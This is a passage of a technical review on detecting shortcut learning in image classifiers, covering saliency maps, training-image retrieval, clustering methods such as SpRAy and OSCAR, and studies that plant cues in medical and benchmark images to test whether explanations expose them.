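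In the numerical validation that Bacha and George describe as masking and retraining, the retraining is a single extra step. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set. For each of 50 test images, they selected the 20 most helpful images from the remaining 10% and masked each one by replacing all but its top-ranked pixels with the dataset's mean colour. They took one training step on the masked image and measured the change in the test loss. For comparison, they did the same while keeping an equal number of random pixels.

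| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, top-ranked | Change in test loss, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The top-ranked pixels were more useful than random ones at every level up to 60%, but at 70% the difference was no longer statistically significant. The maps therefore contain information about which pixels would help in a further training step. It is less certain whether those pixels shaped the original network, because it had never trained on these images. As with ROAR, part of the gap may also arise because random pixels are more scattered than the top-ranked pixels of a smoothed map. The 1,000 pairs of images share only 50 test images, which probably makes the published confidence intervals too narrow.

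### Whether training images help people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether training images help people judge a classifier's predictions better than saliency maps do. They showed 320 laypeople a photograph, the classifier's top label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score. Others saw a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph in feature space.

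| Shown besides the confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Nearest images had an advantage on ImageNet even though every participant had already seen three random training images of the predicted class before each question. In a typical case where they helped, the classifier had labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeet images showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, whereas a heatmap only highlighted the bird.

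With dog breeds, the nearest images made people less accurate overall. Two-thirds of the classifier's labels in the test were wrong, and half of those errors came from photographs that the researchers had altered to fool it. On the altered photographs, both heatmaps and nearest images tended to lead people to accept the wrong label, because the nearest images often showed a nearly identical breed. When results on the unaltered photographs were weighted to reflect how often the classifier is right in practice, people shown nearest images reached 82.9% accuracy, the classifier alone reached 81.1%, and people shown heatmaps did worse than the classifier. Nearest images are therefore most useful to people who can see the relevant difference, which is some reason to expect them to help radiologists more than laypeople.

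Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest images averaged 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%, though such small groups prove little. Nguyen and colleagues also compared laypeople's accuracy with how well each map overlapped a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations never exceeded 0.22, so maps that marked the right object were hardly more useful than maps that didn't.

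All the neighbours came from the predicted class, so the participants could not see which other classes the classifier had nearly chosen. *PCNN* (2023) compares showing five neighbours from the top class with showing one neighbour from each of several likely classes, and reports that the second improves people's accuracy. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) adds matching patches to show people which parts of the two images correspond.

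The evidence from medicine is encouraging but thin. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. They found the most consistently positive results for explanations based on examples, which 11 of the studies had tested. In one study with 16 readers, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The largest study in this group had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and the examples were artificial images showing how a prediction could change, not training images. In another study, with six clinicians, examples and descriptions of features increased confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

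### A practical check

The following procedure uses the strengths of each method and accounts for the instability of the scores. It explains individual predictions. Searching the whole dataset would require other methods, such as clustering its saliency maps.

1. Choose test images from the new source, including confident errors if labels are available, and some correctly classified images for comparison.
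2. For each one, retrieve about ten nearest neighbours in feature space from all classes, not only the predicted one. Then retrieve the images with the highest and lowest gradient cosine. The cosine depends on the label, so for an unlabelled image it is worth trying both the predicted label and the most likely alternative.
3. Repeat the retrieval with at least one network trained from a different seed, and set aside images that appear for almost every prediction, since they are probably outliers. They may still deserve a check for wrong labels.
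4. Compare the retrieved images with a random sample of the same class. If 8 of 10 have a metal token but only 20% of the class does, the token probably matters to the network. If the whole class has it, the comparison is useless and only a map of the training images can help.
5. Compute maps of the retrieved images and compare them with the map of the test image.
6. Test any suspected cue directly, by adding it to test images that lack it and removing it from those that have it. A red square that turns "cow" into "sheep" is stronger evidence than any ranking.

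Several findings should lower trust in a sensible-looking map. The most serious is a training map that marks something absent from the test image, such as the red square, especially if adding it to the test image changes the prediction. Trust should also fall if the neighbours share a hospital, scanner or marker but not the disease, if the prediction depends on very few training images, as in the ridge example, or if the most helpful images have doubtful labels. If the retrieved images change completely with the seed, the retrieval can't support the map, but this alone doesn't show that the map is wrong.

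## Searching a training set for recurring saliency patterns

Suppose a saliency map of a horse photograph marks the bottom left corner. The classifier may rely on such corners in general, it may have reacted to something odd in this photograph, or the map may be noisy. The map also can't show how often the thing in the corner appears in pictures of other classes, and therefore whether it could have predicted the label during training. Retrieving similar training images helps explain one prediction, but someone must first pick a prediction worth explaining.

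Looking at a handful of maps is not much better. If a cue appears in 20% of a class, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of five randomly chosen maps will show it. If it appears in 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of fifty maps will show it, and a person who sees it once may dismiss it. Among 5,000 images, the 2% cue would produce about 100 similar maps, which a computer can group. Training images are a good place to look because any shortcut the model learned must occur in them, while new test images may lack it.

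### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) automated part of this search in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, has five steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image of a class.
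2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which makes them easier to compare.
3. Build a graph that links each map to the maps most like it.
4. Divide the graph into clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
5. Inspect the images and maps in each cluster, especially the unusual ones, and decide whether the cue is legitimate.

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and works back through the network. At each layer it divides the relevance $R_j$ of neuron $j$ among that neuron's inputs, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

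$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k}z_{kj}}R_j$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The pixel scores therefore add up to the class score.

The number of clusters comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. In the simplest version, this matrix is $L=D-A$, where $A$ contains the similarities between maps and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each map's total similarity to the others. For example, if three maps mark a horse and three mark a corner, with a similarity of 1 within each trio and 0.01 between them, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.06 and then 3.03 four times. The jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates that there are two clusters, but not whether either is a mistake.

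### The horse and the photographer's mark

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small image patches to a linear model. They were compared on average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above the rest. The two scored almost the same for horses, with 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. For dogs, the network scored much higher, with 76% against 42%.

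LRP maps suggested why horses were an exception. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps mainly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright mark. Searching the dataset, the researchers found that such marks appeared in about 20% of the horse pictures and were distinctive of that class. Users of the benchmark had overlooked them for almost a decade. The test pictures contained the marks too, so the shortcut raised the test score.

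The researchers then removed the mark from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These tests used individual pictures, but together with the count of marks in the dataset, they leave little doubt that the classifier had learned to use the mark to identify horses.

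SpRAy sorted the classifier's horse maps into four clusters: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the mark in upright pictures, and the mark in wide pictures. The mark formed two clusters, probably because resizing moved it to different places in upright and wide pictures.

The researchers already knew about the mark from individual maps, so the horse case shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. The aeroplane case is better evidence that the search is useful. The neural network needed square pictures, so software filled the empty borders by repeating the outermost pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips in aeroplane pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used these strips. Large eigengaps for the aeroplane class led them to the cluster of maps that showed this, and changing the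 padding then strongly affected the network's output.

### Clustering what happens inside the network

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues applied this kind of search to medicine in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (January 2025). Their framework combines finding a suspicious cluster, labelling the affected examples and correcting the model. They tested it on real artefacts and on ones they had planted in one class of each dataset.

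| Dataset | Examples | Real artefacts | Planted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | 25,331 | Plasters, rulers, skin markings, reflections | Black microscope-like border in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, endoscopy | 10,662 | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
| PTB-XL, heart recordings | 21,837 | None studied | Static noise in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

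SpRAy can be run on ordinary saliency maps or on relevance scores from inside the network. The internal version keeps only the highest relevance that each learned feature reaches anywhere in the image, so a ruler on the left and a ruler at the top have similar scores even though their saliency maps hardly overlap. In a ResNet50 that classified skin lesions, both versions found the black border, which is always in the same place. Only the internal version grouped the melanoma images that contained rulers, while clustering the ordinary maps left those images scattered among the rest.

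People still have to judge each cluster, because an unusual one may reflect a rare but medically valid sign. Pahde and colleagues recommend that developers and medical experts do this together. Finding every affected image would take much longer, so they fit a concept activation vector $h$, a direction in the network's internal feature space that separates examples with the artefact from examples without it. Each remaining example gets the score

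$$s=h^\top a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of its internal features. People check the highest-scoring examples, correct the labels, and fit $h$ again.

In VGG16, a convolutional network, the AUC for finding pacemakers depended on the layer, rising from 0.70 in an early layer to 0.98 in a later one. The ranking also revealed rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. However, the researchers fitted the vectors to existing artefact labels, so a search that starts from a few images in a cluster may perform worse.

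RR-ClArC, which trains the network further while penalising changes in its output along $h$, was the best correction for ResNet50. The table shows accuracy when every test image contains the planted artefact.

| Planted artefact | ResNet50 before | ResNet50 after | Vision transformer before | Vision transformer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black border | 28% | 76% | 27% | 31% |
| Timestamp | 62% | 96% | 42% | 42% |
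| Brightness | 44% | 79% | 25% | 31% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by no more than about one percentage point. The correction worked well for ResNet50 but barely helped the transformer. Penalising the input gradient inside the artefact helped the transformer more, raising its accuracy to 59% with the black border and 54% with the timestamp, but both figures were still far below its accuracy on clean images.

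Another method subtracts the artefact's direction from the model's internal features without training. This can damage legitimate features that overlap with that direction. On clean skin images, the method cut VGG16's accuracy from 85% to 42%. Applying it only to images that seemed to contain the artefact avoided almost all of this loss.

Saliency maps would have been a poor measure of the improvement. For ResNet50 with the black border, accuracy rose by 48 points, but the share of LRP relevance on the artefact fell only from 55% to 42%. All these results are for planted artefacts, so they don't show how much a correction for rulers or pacemakers would help.

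### Comparing three models with OSCAR

Clustering depends on someone recognising the cue, which is hard if the cue is, for example, a sign of the patient's sex in a brain scan. OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced that December in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, doesn't require anyone to see the cue. Instead, the auditor names a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and compares three models:

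- the test model, which is the one under audit
- a balanced model, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is about equally common for each label
- an attribute model, trained on the balanced data to predict the attribute itself

OSCAR computes each model's maps for a set of test images, divides every map into regions and ranks the regions by their average score. The median rank of each region over all the images gives one overall ranking per model. If the test model uses the attribute as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's more than the balanced model can explain. The measure of this is a partial correlation:

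$$\rho_{TA\cdot B}=\frac{\rho_{TA}-\rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

Here $T$, $A$ and $B$ stand for the test, attribute and balanced models. Suppose the balanced model's ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the other two rankings. If those two have a correlation of 0.49 with each other, their partial correlation is zero, because the balanced model's ranking accounts for all of their similarity. If their correlation is 0.8, their partial correlation is 0.61.

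The researchers trained test models on deliberately skewed data and found high partial correlations on all three datasets. The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, faces | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
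| ADNI, brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

These were extreme cases, because only 50 of the 10,000 training images in the face and X-ray data broke the link between attribute and label, so the test model learned almost the same labels as the attribute model. When Achara and colleagues raised the share of such images in steps to 40%, the partial correlation fell towards zero on X-rays and below zero on faces. It should fall somewhat, since the test model's training data were becoming more like the balanced model's. Achara and colleagues take the difference between faces and X-rays to mean that gender cues in faces are localised and sex cues in X-rays are diffuse, but acknowledge that this is uncertain.

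The measure was more informative than a common alternative, which checks whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the model's internal features. For ResNet50 on faces, that classifier's AUC barely changed, from 0.98 with the most skewed training data to 0.97 with balanced data. OSCAR's p-values are less trustworthy because they come from shuffling the regions as if they were independent. ResNet50's Grad-CAM grid has only 49 cells, but the researchers divided each face and X-ray into at least 64 regions, so neighbouring regions share information and the p-values are probably too small.

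A more direct test weakened the model's internal features in the regions that OSCAR had linked to the attribute and strengthened them in the regions it had linked to the task. For ResNet50 on faces, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the map left it at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% for ResNet50 and fell slightly for InceptionV3.

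### Shortcuts that change place

A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut whose position varies between images. For example, a tag might be in the top left quarter of half the images and in the bottom right quarter of the others, with the model always relying on it most.

| Quarter | Rank, tag top left | Rank, tag bottom right | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
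| Top right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The top right quarter comes first, although it never contains the tag. Achara, Manickam and colleagues, who include several of OSCAR's developers, raise this objection to OSCAR in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026).

Their alternative keeps the three models but calculates the partial correlation separately for each image. A shortcut map shows which regions make the test model agree with the attribute model, controlling for the balanced model. A task map shows which regions make the test model agree with the balanced model, controlling for the attribute model. The method then groups images with similar pairs of maps, using either K-means, which puts each image in one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows an image to belong partly to several.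 The main experiments use non-negative matrix factorisation with eight groups.

In the shortcut maps, a region's score is the product of two residuals, each measuring how far a model's rank for the region departs from what the third model predicts. Two negative residuals, say −2 and −1.5, multiply to +3, so a bright region may be one that both models rank as less important than predicted.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. In one group of faces, 90% of the ten most typical images showed men, 80% showed blond hair, and the model misclassified 90%, compared with about 13% of all test images. That group is not representative, because the researchers displayed the two of eight groups with the highest error rates. In a broader test, they estimated each group's error rate from half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest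 fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors across the datasets and for both types of network.

They also used the maps to suppress shortcut regions and strengthen task regions inside the model, and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups of people or images. These are the gaps for a vision transformer, in percentage points, with a balanced model for comparison.

| Dataset | Attribute | Original gap | After one round | After five rounds | Balanced model |
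|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 23.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| CheXpert | Sex | 36.9 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 41.6 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Camelyon17, lymph nodes | Medical centre | 31.6 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 11 |
| ISIC2019 | Source of the images | 38.2 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 14 |

Maps for groups of images generally reduced the gap more than a single map for the dataset, which supports the objection to OSCAR. But balanced training data reduced it far more than any of these interventions. With ResNet50, one round reduced the gap by 0.1 to 7.7 points.

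### What these searches miss

A search for unusual clusters can miss a cue that appears in every image of a class. If all the horse pictures had contained the photographer's mark, their maps might have formed one large cluster that looked like normal behaviour. In the medical framework, recordings with static noise formed a cluster, but it was not an outlier because half the class had the noise. Inspecting the largest clusters and the average map for each class can help. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the water at the bottom of the picture for almost all boats, and the average map for boats revealed this. Seeing what the classifier does without the cue still requires a picture that lacks it, such as a photograph of a shipwreck on land, which the classifier labelled "aeroplane".

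Cues without a location are difficult for a different reason. A hospital's staining or scanner settings can alter a whole image, so there may be no region for a map to highlight. Internal relevance scores separated the artificially brightened X-rays from the others, but Pahde and colleagues found the brightness hard to recognise in images illustrating the features involved. On Camelyon17, where stains and scanners differ between medical centres, one round of suppressing and strengthening regions reduced the transformer's gap by 3.1 points, the smallest improvement among the five datasets.

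A search can also fail when it finds the right cluster but nobody recognises it as suspicious. Experts had already inspected the maps that contained the blue strips beside the aeroplanes. The X-rays in a cluster might share a rare disease, a portable scanner or both, and the maps may not show which one affects the model's prediction.

OSCAR and its successor avoid this problem only by requiring the auditor to name the attribute in advance, so they can't reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. They also need enough examples of every combination of label and attribute to train a balanced model. Even in CelebA, a large public collection of faces, the researchers had only 1,374 of the 2,500 blond men they wanted for training.

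## Whether explanations expose a shortcut nobody suspected

A shortcut is known if the person checking a model already suspects the cue, and unknown otherwise. Demonstrations of saliency maps usually involve cues that are known or easy to recognise. In one famous case, a classifier identified wolves by the snow in the background, and a LIME map highlighted the snow. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that significantly fewer people trusted the classifier after seeing an explanation that revealed the problem. But people can easily recognise snow and guess that it is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. An engineer who receives a finished model for reading X-rays may not know which cue to look for and may have no images that contain it.

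### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations in the harder case, where nobody suspects the shortcut. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each training set, they planted one of three cues in a single class: a small text tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

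They then checked that each network had learned to use its cue. Let $g(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for an image $x$ without the cue, $s(x)$ the same image with the cue added, and $j$ the class that had the cue in training. The spurious score is

$$P\big(g(s(x))=j\;\big|\;g(x)\neq j\big)$$

If a network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag changes 90 of those predictions to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network a shortcut model if its score was above 0.85, and a normal model if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They trained five networks of each kind with different random seeds.

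### Results when the cue is known

The first measure simulates a person who knows the cue and computes a map of an image that contains it. It uses SSIM to compare a shortcut model's map with the correct explanation, which marks the cue and nothing else. A false-alarm measure compares the shortcut model's map of the image with a normal model's map. A variant compares the normal model's map with the explanation that would be correct for the shortcut model. High values on either false-alarm measure mean that a map could lead someone to accuse a sound model. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

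| Maps compared, tagged images | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model and correct explanation | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model and the same explanation | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The maps marked the tag when the model used it, but they also marked it, somewhat less clearly, when the model didn't. Dark areas that a map shares with the correct explanation may account for part of each score, so the gap between the first two rows is more informative than either row. The gap ranges from 0.09 for the input gradient to 0.21 for integrated gradients. For dog photographs, the input gradient's gap was negative, as normal models' maps scored 0.76 against the tag-only explanation and maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.71.

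Blur was much harder to find. In hand X-rays, the similarity to the correct explanation was only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the researchers knew what they had blurred.

They also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. When they tested for the shortcuts directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between shortcut and normal models.

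Software can propose concepts automatically by dividing images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also relies on segments. Its method tabulates the average saliency of each meaningful region and detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images. The blur result suggests that this method would also have trouble detecting a cue that has no outline.

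### Influence rankings and the blinded study

Because influence estimates are unreliable for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues computed them for linear models trained to imitate the networks. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs. When a test image contained the cue, the training images ranked most influential for a shortcut model included more images with the cue, and this held for all three cues, including the blur.

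However, someone must first choose a test image that contains the cue. On ordinary images, the researchers measured the share of top-ranked training images that came from the test image's own class, and found no significant difference between shortcut and normal models. When the cue was present, this share rose for shortcut models, presumably because all the training images with the cue belonged to one class. It could therefore mislead a developer who used it to measure quality.

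The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants that the classifier might rely on a false cue, but did not tell the others, the blinded group. Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend using the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

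| Explanation | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, shortcut model | Warned, normal model | Warned, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led blinded participants to reject the shortcut model, and that only TCAV led participants who had been warned to reject it. This is fair if rejection means a median rating below 3. But each explanation lowered the blinded group's median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks all three drops as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's median stayed at 4, so these participants rated the faulty model lower than the sound one. Influence rankings lowered the ratings of both models, which suggests general doubt. A drop from "probably yes"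 to undecided might prompt a careful team to investigate, but it would not stop a team in a hurry from using the model.

### The value of a normal model for comparison

The remaining measure, called cause for concern, simulates someone who has only images without the cue. It compares a shortcut model's map of such an image with a normal model's map. High similarity means the shortcut has little effect on the map.

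For the tag in hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.37 for the input gradient, 0.39 for SmoothGrad, 0.35 for integrated gradients and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. By Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb, an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 indicates weak similarity, so for three of the four methods, the maps from shortcut and normal models looked rather different, even on images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless take these results as evidence that saliency maps do not reveal an unknown cue. With the blur, the maps differed more, with similarities of 0.24 to 0.29 for the same three methods.

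The difference is of little use to an engineer with a single model, who cannot know what the map would have looked like without the shortcut. Even with a normal model for comparison, the difference would be hard to interpret, because two normal models with different random seeds may also produce different maps. The paper does not report how similar such maps were. If their similarity was also about 0.37, the shortcut would have added no visible difference beyond that caused by changing the seed.

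Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, address this problem by comparing many models. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models from different initial weights. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a shortcut model, and tested it on explanations of new images from the other 30 models of each kind. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. Because the test models are new, quirks of particular initial weights cannot produce a high score.

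The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier were ideal, its average loss in bits would be

$$\ell=1-D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of shortcut models and those of normal models. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers rarely come close enough to the ideal for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

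They planted a cue in images from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a corner square, a vertical stripe or noise across the whole image. They made the heatmaps with integrated gradients and ranked the training images with TracIn. The table shows accuracy on images without the cue, and "cue class" means the class that had the cue in training.

| Images and cue | Heatmaps, cue class | Heatmaps, other classes | Rankings, cue class | Rankings, other classes |
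|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 83.7% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| dSprites, stripe | 90.1% | 68.9% | 89.2% | 82.9% |
| dSprites, noise | 85.7% | 61.0% | 88.4% | 70.7% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% | 81.7% | 61.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.3% | 99.7% | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 100% | 98.4% | 90.8% | 64.5% |

This is strong evidence that the explanations contain traces of a shortcut even when the cue is unrelated to both the image and its class. The classifier sorted the 3dshapes heatmaps almost perfectly, but Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in them. A person could therefore fail the blinded test even though the information was in the map.

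The results also show that SSIM is a poor guide to whether a difference is detectable. For 3dshapes with the square, the cause-for-concern similarity was 0.83, which counts as high, yet the classifier was always right. In a separate check, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on that measure and ideal heatmaps scored 0.991. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity near zero for random images, so the high scores may come from how the maps were scaled. If pixel values are very small, the constants in the SSIM formula dominate and almost any two maps score as similar.

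However, the reply does not give the engineer a working detector. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on models with the same kind of cue, so they had to know the cue to produce the 100 shortcut models. A more useful test would check whether a classifier trained on squares and stripes can recognise models that rely on something else. The images were also far simpler than X-rays. The balanced model that Achara and colleagues use in OSCAR is a more practical comparison, but it requires a named attribute.

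### Planted artefacts in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested a wider range of methods on the detection of enlarged hearts in the CheXpert collection. They added one of three artefacts to the images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part. The artefact appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images with enlarged hearts and in none of the others. The test images had the same proportions, so the AUC rose with contamination, to almost 1 at 100%.

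The main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that fall among the top 10% of pixels in the saliency map. It should be near 0 when the training data were clean and rise as the model comes to rely on the artefact. A second measure is the correlation between the maps of an image with and without the artefact. If adding the artefact reverses the prediction, the map should change too.

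They applied five methods to a ResNet50: Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates an altered X-ray with a different prediction. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable, which makes a map for each disease and feeds the maps into a logistic regression. SHAP and Attri-Net did best overall. SHAP was excellent at finding tags but struggled with the bright lines, probably because a long line, unlike a small tag, doesn't fit inside one of its image regions. In the examples shown, only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way people could interpret. Guided Backprop's sensitivity scores were similar whether or not the training data contained the artefact.

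Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. Their evidence supports this only for known artefacts, because the scores depend on knowing where the artefact is, and no people took part in the test. The scoring included only images whose prediction changed when the researchers added the artefact. In the clean-data condition, these are images in which the artefact did affect the model, perhaps because it hid part of the heart. A faithful map might well mark the artefact in these images, so a score above 0 would not necessarily be a false alarm.

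A small example from MICCAI Educational Challenge's *When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook, shows how much the choice of method can matter. A network learned to classify children's chest X-rays with a bright square in one corner for pneumonia and in the opposite corner for normal lungs. It was 100% accurate on marked test images and 67.1% accurate on unmarked ones. For one marked image, the share of the total saliency inside the square was:

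| Saliency method | Share inside the square |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2% |
| Input gradient | 26% |
| SmoothGrad | 27% |
| Integrated gradients | 57% |
| Occlusion | 100% |

Grad-CAM gave the square, which covered 1.6% of the image, hardly more weight than a uniform map would have. Removing both possible markers lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia from almost 100% to 40%, which was clearer evidence than most of the maps provided. The comparison involves a single image, and occlusion had an advantage because the hidden patches were the same size as the square.

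### Removing the relevant anatomy

The spurious score and the corner square show that changing an image can settle whether a model uses a cue, but only if someone can name the cue. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that requires only knowledge of where the disease should be visible. If a model can still detect the disease in images with that anatomy removed, it must be using something else.

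They took 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and trained networks to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, partial lung collapse, air around the lungs and fluid around the lungs. Separate networks learned from five versions of the images:

- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangular box around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs
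- only the box around the lungs

The box removes the outline of the lungs, which could itself give away a disease, and much of the heart.

With the same masking in training and testing, the AUC for fluid ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74, even for networks trained and tested without any of the image inside the box. Some of this performance could come from visible signs of a patient's age or sex, so Sourget and colleagues also trained a simple model on birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUC was 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia. The image borders therefore contained information about disease beyond these three facts.

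Training on masked images avoids most of the missingness bias, but it shows which shortcuts the dataset offers, not which ones an ordinary model uses. To test what ordinary models use, the researchers gave masked images to the networks trained on full ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, the AUC for pneumonia, partial collapse and fluid was close to chance or below it. This is worrying, but the masks were unfamiliar to these networks, and a tight outline can cut away real signs of disease. Fluid, for example, collects around the lungs, and the AUC recovered considerably when the whole box was visible.

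A radiology resident with five years' experience examined 75 images, 15 for each type of masking, to check whether the masked images still contained signs a doctor could use. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found 2. One was an enlarged heart that remained visible because only the lungs had been removed. The resident also had difficulty with some full images, partly because the beam direction was not given. The result supports the case for shortcuts, but with one reader and so few images, it doesn't measure how common they are.

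Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks on full images from ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Networks trained on images with the box around the lungs masked out had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full images. This is consistent with the border cues being specific to PadChest. But for the networks trained on masked images, the test images were unmasked as well as from a new source, so the comparison overstates the effect of changing the source.

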